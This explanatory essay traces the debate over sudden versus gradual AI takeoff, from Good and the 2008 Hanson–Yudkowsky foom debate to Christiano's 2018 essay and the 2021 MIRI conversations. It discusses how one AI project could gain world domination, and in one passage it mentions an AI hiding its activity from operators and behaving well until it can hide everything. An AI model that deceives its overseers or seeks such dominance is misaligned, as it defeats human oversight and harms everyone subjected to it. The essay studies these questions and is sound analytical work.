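# The dispute over sudden and gradual AI takeoff, from the 2008 foom debate to the 2021 MIRI conversations and the evidence since

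## What does "AI takeoff" mean, and what can people disagree about?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability, or something weaker, to ability far beyond any human's. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued since 2008 about how that period will go. Some expect a single project to build a system that improves itself and outstrips everyone else within hours, months or at most a few years. Others expect many developers and firms to advance together, each generation of systems somewhat better than the last, so that the change spreads visibly through the economy.

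Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, began the argument on a blog. They used the word "foom" for a very fast, self-driven rise in one AI system's ability. The blogger Scott Alexander explained why the disagreement matters in practice in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If takeoff is gradual, people can test systems a little below human level, learn from the failures and involve governments. If it is sudden, they have to rely on whatever safety methods they have already developed.

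### Good's argument

The idea behind the dispute is older than the 2008 debate. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would probably not take long to overtake human powers. The version usually cited is by I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.

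Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can, and its successors would be better designers still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop that condition, though *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) keeps it. Good's own forecasts had mixed success. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to the passages in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He also guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks more plausible now than it did for most of the intervening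 decades.

Researchers now call the loop in Good's argument recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Good gave a reason to think the loop could exist, but he did not show how strong it would be. In a weak loop, the gains shrink until progress nearly stops. Suppose a machine with a score of 100 designs a successor that scores 110, and the next gains are 5, 2.5, and so on. The scores approach 120 but never pass it. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, there is no such ceiling, but how fast the scores rise still depends on whether a generation takes five years or five minutes.

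Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the same point with a number from reactor physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron gives rise. Below 1, the reaction dies out; above 1, it grows exponentially. He sketched three futures to match:

- With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which better AI yields ever smaller improvements and hardly pays for itself.
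- With *k* slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy.
- With *k* well above 1 and quick returns there is an "intelligence explosion", also known as hard takeoff or foom.

"Quick returns" carries a lot of weight in that last case. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, came out with a delay. Had the prompt neutrons alone reached the same *k*, Yudkowsky noted, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or about 1,200 times as fast. The counterpart of the delay in AI is the time it takes to turn an improvement into the next improvement. Rewriting software might take days, while building a chip factory takes years. (Yudkowsky was explicit that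 he offered the pile as a simple process to start from, and not as evidence that AI will behave like uranium.)

Recursive improvement also comes in degrees. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, gave an example in *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), part of her reading-group notes on Bostrom's book. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its own staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This is technically recursive improvement, but the effect is too small to notice. The feedback starts to dominate at what Bostrom calls the "crossover", after which a system's further progress comes mainly from its own work rather than that of the people around it.

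### Three questions that "fast or slow" runs together

Someone who asks whether takeoff will be fast may want to know how long it will take in calendar time. Often, though, they are asking whether AI ability will jump above its previous trend. A takeoff without large jumps is continuous, whatever its speed. A discontinuity is a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, so researchers state its size in years. Sometimes the question is whether takeoff will be local, with one system or project pulling far ahead of everyone else, or distributed, with many developers and firms advancing together through trade, copying and shared methods.

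How fast AI improves and whether it improves discontinuously are separate questions. Suppose AI ability, in some agreed unit, has doubled every month for years and continues to do so. It grows by a factor of 4,096 in a year, which is extremely fast, but there is no discontinuity, and anyone could have predicted the growth by extending the earlier trend. Now suppose instead that ability doubles every ten years, except that one discovery multiplies it by eight overnight. The discovery is a discontinuity because it delivers three doublings at once, equal to thirty years of progress at the usual rate. Progress then returns to its earlier slow pace.

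Neither case settles whether one project dominates. If a rival is always exactly six months behind the leader, the leader is about 3.5 per cent ahead when ability doubles every ten years, but 64 times as capable as the rival when it doubles every month. If the rival can copy each advance within a week, the lead under monthly doubling shrinks to about 17 per cent. So a faster takeoff does make a local one easier, but a lot also depends on how quickly methods spread to rivals, which is separate from the speed of takeoff.

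Some participants in the dispute hold these mixed positions. Hanson is usually cited as a believer in "slow" takeoff, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson predicted the world economy would double in between a month and a year after machine intelligence arrived. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Hanson objected to the idea that one project would produce this growth alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has described the opposite mixture. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, lists him as expecting that no project will suddenly leap past the rest of the world, but that one could still get massively ahead, for instance by turning a small lead into a large one.

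Whether a takeoff is continuous also depends on what one measures. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can observe it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The underlying quantity grew at the same rate throughout, so a historian who later found the right measure could plot it as a smooth curve, even though people living through it would have called it sudden. Much of the later argument between gradualists and their critics is about whether such a curve would be reassuring.

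People can also disagree about how well humans will keep up with AI. One participant in the forum discussion *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* distinguished the clock speed of an intelligence explosion from the strength of the coupling between humans and AI. Humans who can use AI systems, learn from them and study their internals advance with them to some extent. The participant argued that clock speed decides whether takeoff looks discontinuous when coupling is weak, but that the size of the largest single jump in ability may matter more when it is strong.

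### Bostrom's classes, overhang and decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the field its best-known definitions in *Superintelligence*. He sorted takeoffs purely by the clock, starting when a machine reaches human level and stopping when it is radically superintelligent. In Grace's summary of the chapter the three classes are:

| Bostrom's class | Time from human level to superintelligence |
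|---|---|
| Fast | minutes to days |
| Moderate | months or years |
| Slow | decades or centuries |

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and a slow one possible. He reasoned from a simplified formula in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). He expected effort to rise once a machine reached human level, first because people would devote more resources to it and later because the machine would help improve itself. He also saw several reasons why resistance might fall.

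Bostrom uses "slow" for a much slower takeoff than most later writers do. When Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for slow takeoff in 2018, he meant that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. A takeoff could meet that test and still go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few years, which Bostrom would call "moderate". This difference in usage alone has caused many confused arguments.

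Bostrom expected resistance to fall partly because of what he called an overhang, meaning resources already in place that a new method could suddenly put to use. The standard example is hardware. If researchers find the right software only after computers have become cheap and plentiful, they can immediately run huge numbers of copies or run it very fast. Written material is another example, since a machine that learned to read at human level could quickly absorb the internet. Grace doubted that much of this would be left over, because developers would presumably use every easy source of improvement they could find on the way to human-level AI. Each overhang also gives only a one-time gain. Her doubt about written material has held up well, because developers trained today's language models on a large part of the internet long before those models could do most human work. She was also unpersuaded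 by the argument from effort, observing that the effort going into promising projects rises all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world.

The book's other term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on everyone else. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Bostrom's definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A company whose models are a few months ahead of its rivals' has an ordinary commercial lead. Whether that lead could become decisive depends on how fast AI progresses, how quickly rivals copy the advances, and what the extra ability lets the company do in practice.

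### How developers make present models

When Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate, nobody knew what kind of program would lead to powerful AI. The leading systems now are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as text into an output. During training, a program feeds the network an enormous number of examples, repeatedly measuring how wrong its predictions are and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the error is how badly it guessed the next piece of text. Developers then train the model further on chosen tasks, rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a computer verifies as correct.

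The three most important inputs are training compute, data, and algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and data is what the network learns from. Algorithms are the design of the network and of the training procedure, and they determine how much a developer gets out of the compute and data. Because a better algorithm can reach the same result with fewer operations, researchers often speak of effective compute, which counts software progress as if it were extra hardware. For example, an algorithm that halves the operations needed doubles the effective compute of the same machines.

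As compute and data grow together, the error falls along a remarkably regular curve, close to a power law:

error ∝ *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute and α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the error by the same factor. If α is 0.05, for instance, the factor is about 0.89, so every tenfold increase takes off roughly 11 per cent. Developers call such regularities scaling laws and use small, cheap training runs to predict how a large one will turn out. The regularity applies to average prediction error, however. It does not tell anyone at what point a model will become able to prove a theorem or run a research project, and a smooth fall in error is compatible with quite abrupt gains on particular tasks.

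Training also takes far more computing power than running a single copy of the finished model. A developer that has just trained a model therefore has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it, a modest overhang that results from how models are trained.

### The people and the dates

Hanson and Yudkowsky first debated in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. MIRI published the exchange as a book of the same title (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). MIRI is a non-profit, formerly called the Singularity Institute, that set out to make an intelligence explosion turn out well. Yudkowsky's paper on returns to cognitive investment also appeared in 2013, followed in 2014 by Bostrom's book and another post from Hanson.

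Others then took up the case for gradual takeoff. Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, computer copies of scanned brains, but machine learning progressed much faster than brain scanning. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* restated the case with new arguments that did not depend on emulations. AI Impacts supplied historical evidence by looking for past technologies that had jumped far ahead of their trends. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, produced long reports forecasting when transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution, might arrive and how quickly it would develop. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question at length, partly on Discord, in what became known as the MIRI conversations.

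## Why did Hanson expect growth to spread across the economy?

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with *Fund UberTool?*, a post about an imaginary company. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It will sell almost nothing and keep its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries at once, in effect taking over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance.

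UberTool's plan follows Good's argument, with people and their tools in place of the machine. Hanson accepted that such loops exist. Tools help to improve other tools all the time, and sometimes a group of them improves unusually fast. But these bursts usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had permanently raised the growth rate of the world economy.

### Engelbart's head start

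Douglas Engelbart's work was the nearest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. He understood early that computers were unusually useful for improving computers, and he knew in some detail what the tools would look like. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing.

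If a long head start in tools for making tools were enough to outpace everyone else, Engelbart's group should have done so, though he never suggested that it might take over the world. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As Hanson pointed out in his posts on Engelbart, the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

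Hanson thought that a good tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use it. He did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference to him.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software left the engineers' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that does the inventing. One laboratory that lost its funding is too little evidence to choose between these readings. But it does show that the best tools for making tools are not sufficient, so anyone who expects an AI project to succeed where Engelbart failed has to explain what is different.

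Hanson also had a more general reason to expect many small steps. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 popular article in IEEE Spectrum, he argued that even a spectacular improvement in one part of a complex device improves the whole only a little, and that repeating such improvements helps less each time. Systems with more interacting parts should improve more smoothly, and the world economy has more parts than any other system.

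Hanson later applied this to minds, which he thought work well, as cities do, because of a great many details. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the people there are organised, yet nobody deeply understands why the city works so well. Nor does anybody worry that some genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the proceeds to conquer the world. When Hanson made this comparison to Yudkowsky in 2011, Yudkowsky answered that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. If Yudkowsky is right, a small team could find a much better design.

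### Three growth modes, and perhaps a fourth

Even so, Hanson did not expect slow change. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled two million years of world output as a series of eras, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) credits him with being the first to look at output rather than population over so long a period.

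There are no economic statistics for most of that time. Hanson relied mainly on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked backwards from estimates of population. For the distant past Hanson substituted newer population estimates based on genetic evidence. To join an old mode of growth to a new one he used the formula

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *x* and *y* are the contributions of the old and new economies, each growing exponentially, and *a* controls how abruptly one takes over from the other. If *a* is 1 the two simply add up. A large *a* gives a sudden switch to whichever is bigger, and an *a* close to zero gives a very gradual one. The best fit had *a* = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry it was only 0.094, which suggests that farming and industry mostly helped each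 other.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Begins to dominate | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next change resembled the earlier ones. Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If one divides 6.3 years by these factors, the next doubling time comes out at 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. A third estimate, which uses the growth of animal brains before humans as the earliest mode, gives 2.1 weeks. He thought such a mode might appear within the next century. (Another version of the paper's abstract has the doubling time in days.)

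These numbers are less precise than they look, because they rest on two or three transitions. Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another. When he added four exponentials together instead, the fit was almost as good, with an average error of 1.8 per cent rather than 1.7, but the next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. His preferred model has also matched later growth poorly. At the point where industry takes over, in 2020, the formula implies that world output doubles every 12 or 13 years, but doubling now takes about twice as long.

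The popular article gave a similar forecast, with a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times and a world economy that doubles every week to every month. (Hanson started there from a doubling time of about 15 years, which would really give three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits the 6.3 years of the earlier paper.)

Hanson argued that only a change affecting nearly the whole economy could have such an effect on growth. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cheapen manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output. But wages accounted for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines able to do most mental work would affect almost the whole economy. Firms could build these machines much faster than parents and schools can raise workers, and the cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also put more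 resources into improving computers, which would speed up growth again.

None of this requires a machine that is smarter than a person or that redesigns itself. Hanson could therefore expect growth to explode while doubting that any one project would control it. In *Setting the Stage* he gave a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

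### How far ahead does a winner get?

Hanson treated the question of who would gain from the new growth as an ordinary question about competition. Suppose several firms are designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. How much better will the best product be than the others? In *Friendliness Factors* he listed fifteen things that affect the answer, and four of them did most of the work in the debate:

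- Lumpy design widens the gap. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, a firm can get them all right and win easily, but if it depends on thousands of small ones, luck and skill tend to average out. In a simple model where quality is the average of *n* independent choices, the typical spread between firms shrinks as 1/√*n*, so it is fifty times as wide with 4 choices as with 10,000.
- Information leaks narrow it, because rivals copy whatever works.
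- Shared standards make the leaks more useful. A firm can adopt a competitor's improvement more easily if both products have the same basic design.
- Interdependence spreads the gains. A winner that has to buy parts and services from other firms makes its suppliers richer as well.

Hanson thought that leaks and standards explained why the winners of each successive transition had gained a smaller lead over the rest. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Humans left chimpanzees far behind, since a chimpanzee cannot learn much from watching an engineer. But neighbouring peoples could copy farming and industry. Britain began the industrial revolution and dominated the world for a time, but other countries grew rich from it too.

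Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list, after some argument about Hanson's use of the word "friendly". He wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and focused mostly on that. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept and did not see why AI systems should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools. They also disagreed about leaks, because Yudkowsky expected AIs of different designs to have great difficulty exchanging what they had learned.

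### Content against architecture

As the debate went on, Hanson came to think that the disagreement depended mostly on how lumpy the design of minds is. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small, modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by gathering better content, and developers can share that content through common standards, then the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project pulling far ahead of the others.

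Hanson thought that one project could take over the world only if it found a dense run of powerful architectural insights, each of which helped to find the next. In *Wrapping Up*, he gave the example of twenty insights that each make a system twice as effective. Together they would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought was still nowhere near enough. In his own experience of AI research, he had seen endless variations on a few recycled architectures, in systems with far too little content.

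Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s had written Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. From this work Lenat concluded that architecture is overrated and that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until it had enough to read and learn on its own. By 2008, after 23 years of work, Cyc held millions of items. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible but admitted that Cyc gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

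Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He argued that if someone replaced each English word in it with a random symbol, nothing would remain to connect the symbols to the real world. He would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon, any more than he would fear a dictionary.

Hanson was wrong about a good deal here. In *Shared AI Wins* he called it "pure fantasy" that one could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired architecture. Developers of today's language models do something quite close to that, and they don't enter facts by hand. But in the comments on the same post, he explained that by "content" he meant anything that helps a system direct its attention well, and that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows. Language models get much of their ability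 from the human writing they are trained on. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human with less data, but present models need far more text than any person could read.

### Why brain emulations were supposed to come first

Hanson thought the most likely route to machine intelligence would require little insight into minds. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell turns its inputs into outputs, and run the result on a computer. If the scans and models were accurate enough, the program should behave as the original brain did. Based on trends in computing and scanning, he estimated that this would take about two to six decades.

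*Emulations Go Foom* considers the economics of such a project. While an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost a trillion dollars, nobody would be able to raise the funds. Once the cost fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try. Since Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he expected the leader to be at most about a year ahead. It would use its lead to make the emulation cheaper, and large savings would be easy to find at first, then increasingly hard. As soon as an emulation cost less than the wages of some profession, one of the groups would start selling, even at the risk of leaking its methods, because the revenue would be irresistible.

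Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, pointed out that the first group could choose to scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them at high speed, all starting with the same aims. A government that controlled much of the world's computing hardware could use this workforce to secure itself against rebellion, improve the technology in secret and then disarm everyone else. Hanson answered that a profit-seeking firm would choose people for their skills, and that copies would quarrel as twins do. He found Shulman's scenario paranoid but conceded that one could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running such a project.

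I would weigh that concession heavily, because Shulman's scenario produces a local takeover without a series of brilliant insights. It requires only cheap copying and a workforce that stays united.

Machine learning has since overtaken emulation, but Hanson's points about leaks, customers and suppliers apply to any kind of AI that several firms are trying to sell.

### Sixty doublings in a week

By 10 December 2008 Hanson was losing patience. In *What Core Argument?* he complained that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument and that there was not much there. He tried to put a size on the claim. As a measure of ability he took a system's total capacity to do things, something like its economic product. The world holds roughly ten billion people, or ten orders of magnitude more than one person, and the AI is supposed to start out well below a single human and end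 up stronger than everyone together. Hanson guessed that this meant more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or sixty doublings, in roughly a week. (Twenty orders of magnitude are strictly about 66 doublings. Either way, the AI doubles its capacity every two and a half to three hours.)

Hanson wrote that hardly any specialist in AI or economic growth would predict a sudden takeoff, and the mathematics offered for it did not persuade him. Equations for two quantities that speed each other up may well give infinite growth if they leave out everything else, including diminishing returns. In practice, dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, yet the combined effect is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

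Yudkowsky replied in the comments that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI up to a critical point. From there, he expected it to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology, and by several more afterwards. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

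With this correction, the two men were closer on speed than they sounded. Two to six orders of magnitude are about 7 to 20 doublings. If the AI took the whole two years to reach nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky did not say it would, its ability would double every five to sixteen weeks. That is slower than the rate Hanson had suggested in his paper for the entire world economy, although an AI's ability and the value of everything people produce are different measures. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether one system could grow like this by itself.

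They also argued about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought the human mind's many visible flaws left plenty of room for smarter minds. He said people spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that removing the waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that a person can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

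### The later rounds

At Jane Street in June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

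*Debating Yudkowsky*, which Hanson wrote a few days later, contains his most careful reply on architecture. Yudkowsky had argued that humans completely outclassed chimpanzees after what must have been fairly small changes to the brain. Hanson attributed this to culture. He argued that passing on skills brings little benefit until a species does it well enough, after which the benefits accumulate without a great improvement in the brain's design. He also observed that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. That observation describes the following decade well, though it is less useful for judging whether an AI that does its own research could find better methods.

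In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was playing "reference class tennis", meaning that each side picks the historical comparison that suits it. Hanson replied in February 2013 that he did not believe in one true analogy. He wrote that dozens of factors in growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall rate had risen suddenly and stayed up only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor, he argued, but most new factors do not have that effect. Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, sided with Hanson on Econlib (2013) but was more sceptical. He doubted that superintelligence was plausible at all, because self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Several of his readers objected that they can level off far above human ability.

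In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson wrote that he still did not see why one system, growing mostly through its own internal work, should outpace the rest of the world. Dai and Crowley include his post in their history of the debate.

The next exchange followed AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned entirely by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, since the program hadn't needed the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task and that a large advance there is little evidence of sudden gains across many tasks. The result does show that a good learning method can make human knowledge unnecessary in a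 game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but most economic work has neither.

In 2023, after chatbots had made AI risk a public concern, Hanson restated his doubts about a sudden takeoff by listing the conditions it would require. A system set to improve itself would have to find a method far better than anything its rivals had. The method would have to keep working over an enormous range of improvement and for most kinds of task, and the system's owners would have to fail to notice or stop it in time.

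## Why did Christiano argue in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual?

In *Takeoff speeds*, an essay on his blog The Sideways View, Paul Christiano (2018) reached much the same conclusion as Hanson with a simpler argument. He thought Hanson's detailed claims about messy minds with many parts were irrelevant to how suddenly AI would improve, and he disagreed with many of them. He argued instead that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself, so somebody will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He expected the very powerful AI to have transformed the world before the incredibly powerful one was built.

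### What "slow" means in the essay

Christiano stated his prediction in terms of world output. There will be a complete four-year period in which output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The four years have to be over before the one year begins. (Without that condition the claim would hold for any growing economy, since a year in which output doubles always lies inside some four-year period in which it at least doubles.)

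A takeoff can count as slow even if the economy grows six times as fast as it does today, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes, this is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. In the fast scenario Christiano was arguing against, growth accelerates from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period of growth at around 30 per cent in between.

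Christiano argued in the essay that "slower takeoff means faster progress". Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2040. The one who believes in a slow takeoff must expect AI to be transforming the economy by the mid-2030s, while the other can expect 2039 to look fairly normal. Christiano thought this difference mattered a great deal for planning. He was imagining safety strategies for a world where everything was already going crazy. He thought others were imagining a world like 2018's, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

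MIRI published no detailed reply for more than three years, though a member of its staff explained in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* that this did not mean agreement. Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section on 14 September 2021, and his comments appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He called the slogan about faster progress "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later, so they may well expect large effects later than he does. He was right, because the slogan works only for people who agree on when superintelligence will arrive.

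### Why a slightly worse AI should matter

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect. If a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because the investors would enjoy six months of absurd profits. He thought this argument had held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But there had been excellent reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be a sudden change, and he had not found equally good reasons to expect one from AI.

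Yudkowsky accepted the first premise but thought it proved very little. He argued that people can always find a precursor in hindsight, but a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95 per cent of the ability, or even 10 per cent of the effect. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend of progress in computer Go. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

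He also argued that smooth gains in ability can have abrupt consequences. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. A useful AI may change little if the law keeps it off the market. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes most of the time.

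Christiano had anticipated part of this. He wrote that present AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so AI in between should take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky replied that the delay comes mostly from regulation and bureaucracy, which better technology does not remove. He argued that if governments wanted to double output, they could open their borders and let people build houses.

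Christiano's profit argument explains why firms would build and sell the weaker system, but it doesn't establish how long they could use it before a much stronger one appeared. His test requires that interval to last years. Yudkowsky's examples don't show that it will be short either. He described them as possibilities that nobody had ruled out, meant to show that similar technology doesn't guarantee similar effects.

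### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considered the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and similar in design, but chimpanzees have no science and hardly any technology. He admitted that if evolution had selected mainly for technological skill, the difference would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power, with a little fine-tuning, could radically expand its abilities.

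However, evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for designing tools, doing science or accumulating culture, because their lives depend very little on them. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things but were never selected for. Christiano argued that the traits evolution is optimising change gradually, while other traits can change very quickly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, so usefulness should improve gradually. Scott Alexander illustrated the point in Astral Codex Ten with a company that makes ever better products but has never had a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had overlooked something obvious for years.

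Christiano also used a Bayesian argument to limit how much the example could count against him. Suppose that, even if intelligence improves gradually when somebody optimises for it, evolution had a one-in-three chance of producing a jump like this as a side effect. The jump is then at most three times as likely if intelligence is inherently discontinuous as it is if Christiano is right, so seeing it can at most triple the odds against him. That limit depends on the one-in-three estimate. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few inconvenient facts often deserve a low prior probability.

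Yudkowsky's main reply was that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and natural selection never trained any animal in those subjects. It selected human ancestors for chipping flint axes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. Because natural selection adds a few genes at a time, he argued, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a huge range of new subjects at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

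He conceded that the path might look different when people are deliberately trying to make AI general. Recent systems such as the language model GPT-3 already had a broad but shallow generality that no animal has had. But he did not accept that this difference from evolution meant AI progress would be smooth. Christiano was in effect predicting a particular relationship between technology and its effects, one that differed from the only known case, and treating it as the default.

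Humans and chimpanzees diverged seven million years ago, and the Cambrian was 500 million years ago. Alexander calculated that the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is roughly one year, so on that schedule AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. He called the comparison very forced. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Even so, Alexander was persuaded that the analogy deserves little weight.

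Others have since tried to say what the analogy with human evolution depends on. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought that such changes obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that the real question was whether human designers would miss the equivalent changes to AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that evolution is a very bad model for AI training. Evolution adjusts the genes that build a brain, but each brain starts learning from scratch and loses nearly everything at death. Progress was therefore bound to speed up enormously once people could pass on what they had learned. The essay estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Developers do not train AI by this two-level process, so, it concludes, they should not expect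 the same sudden acceleration.

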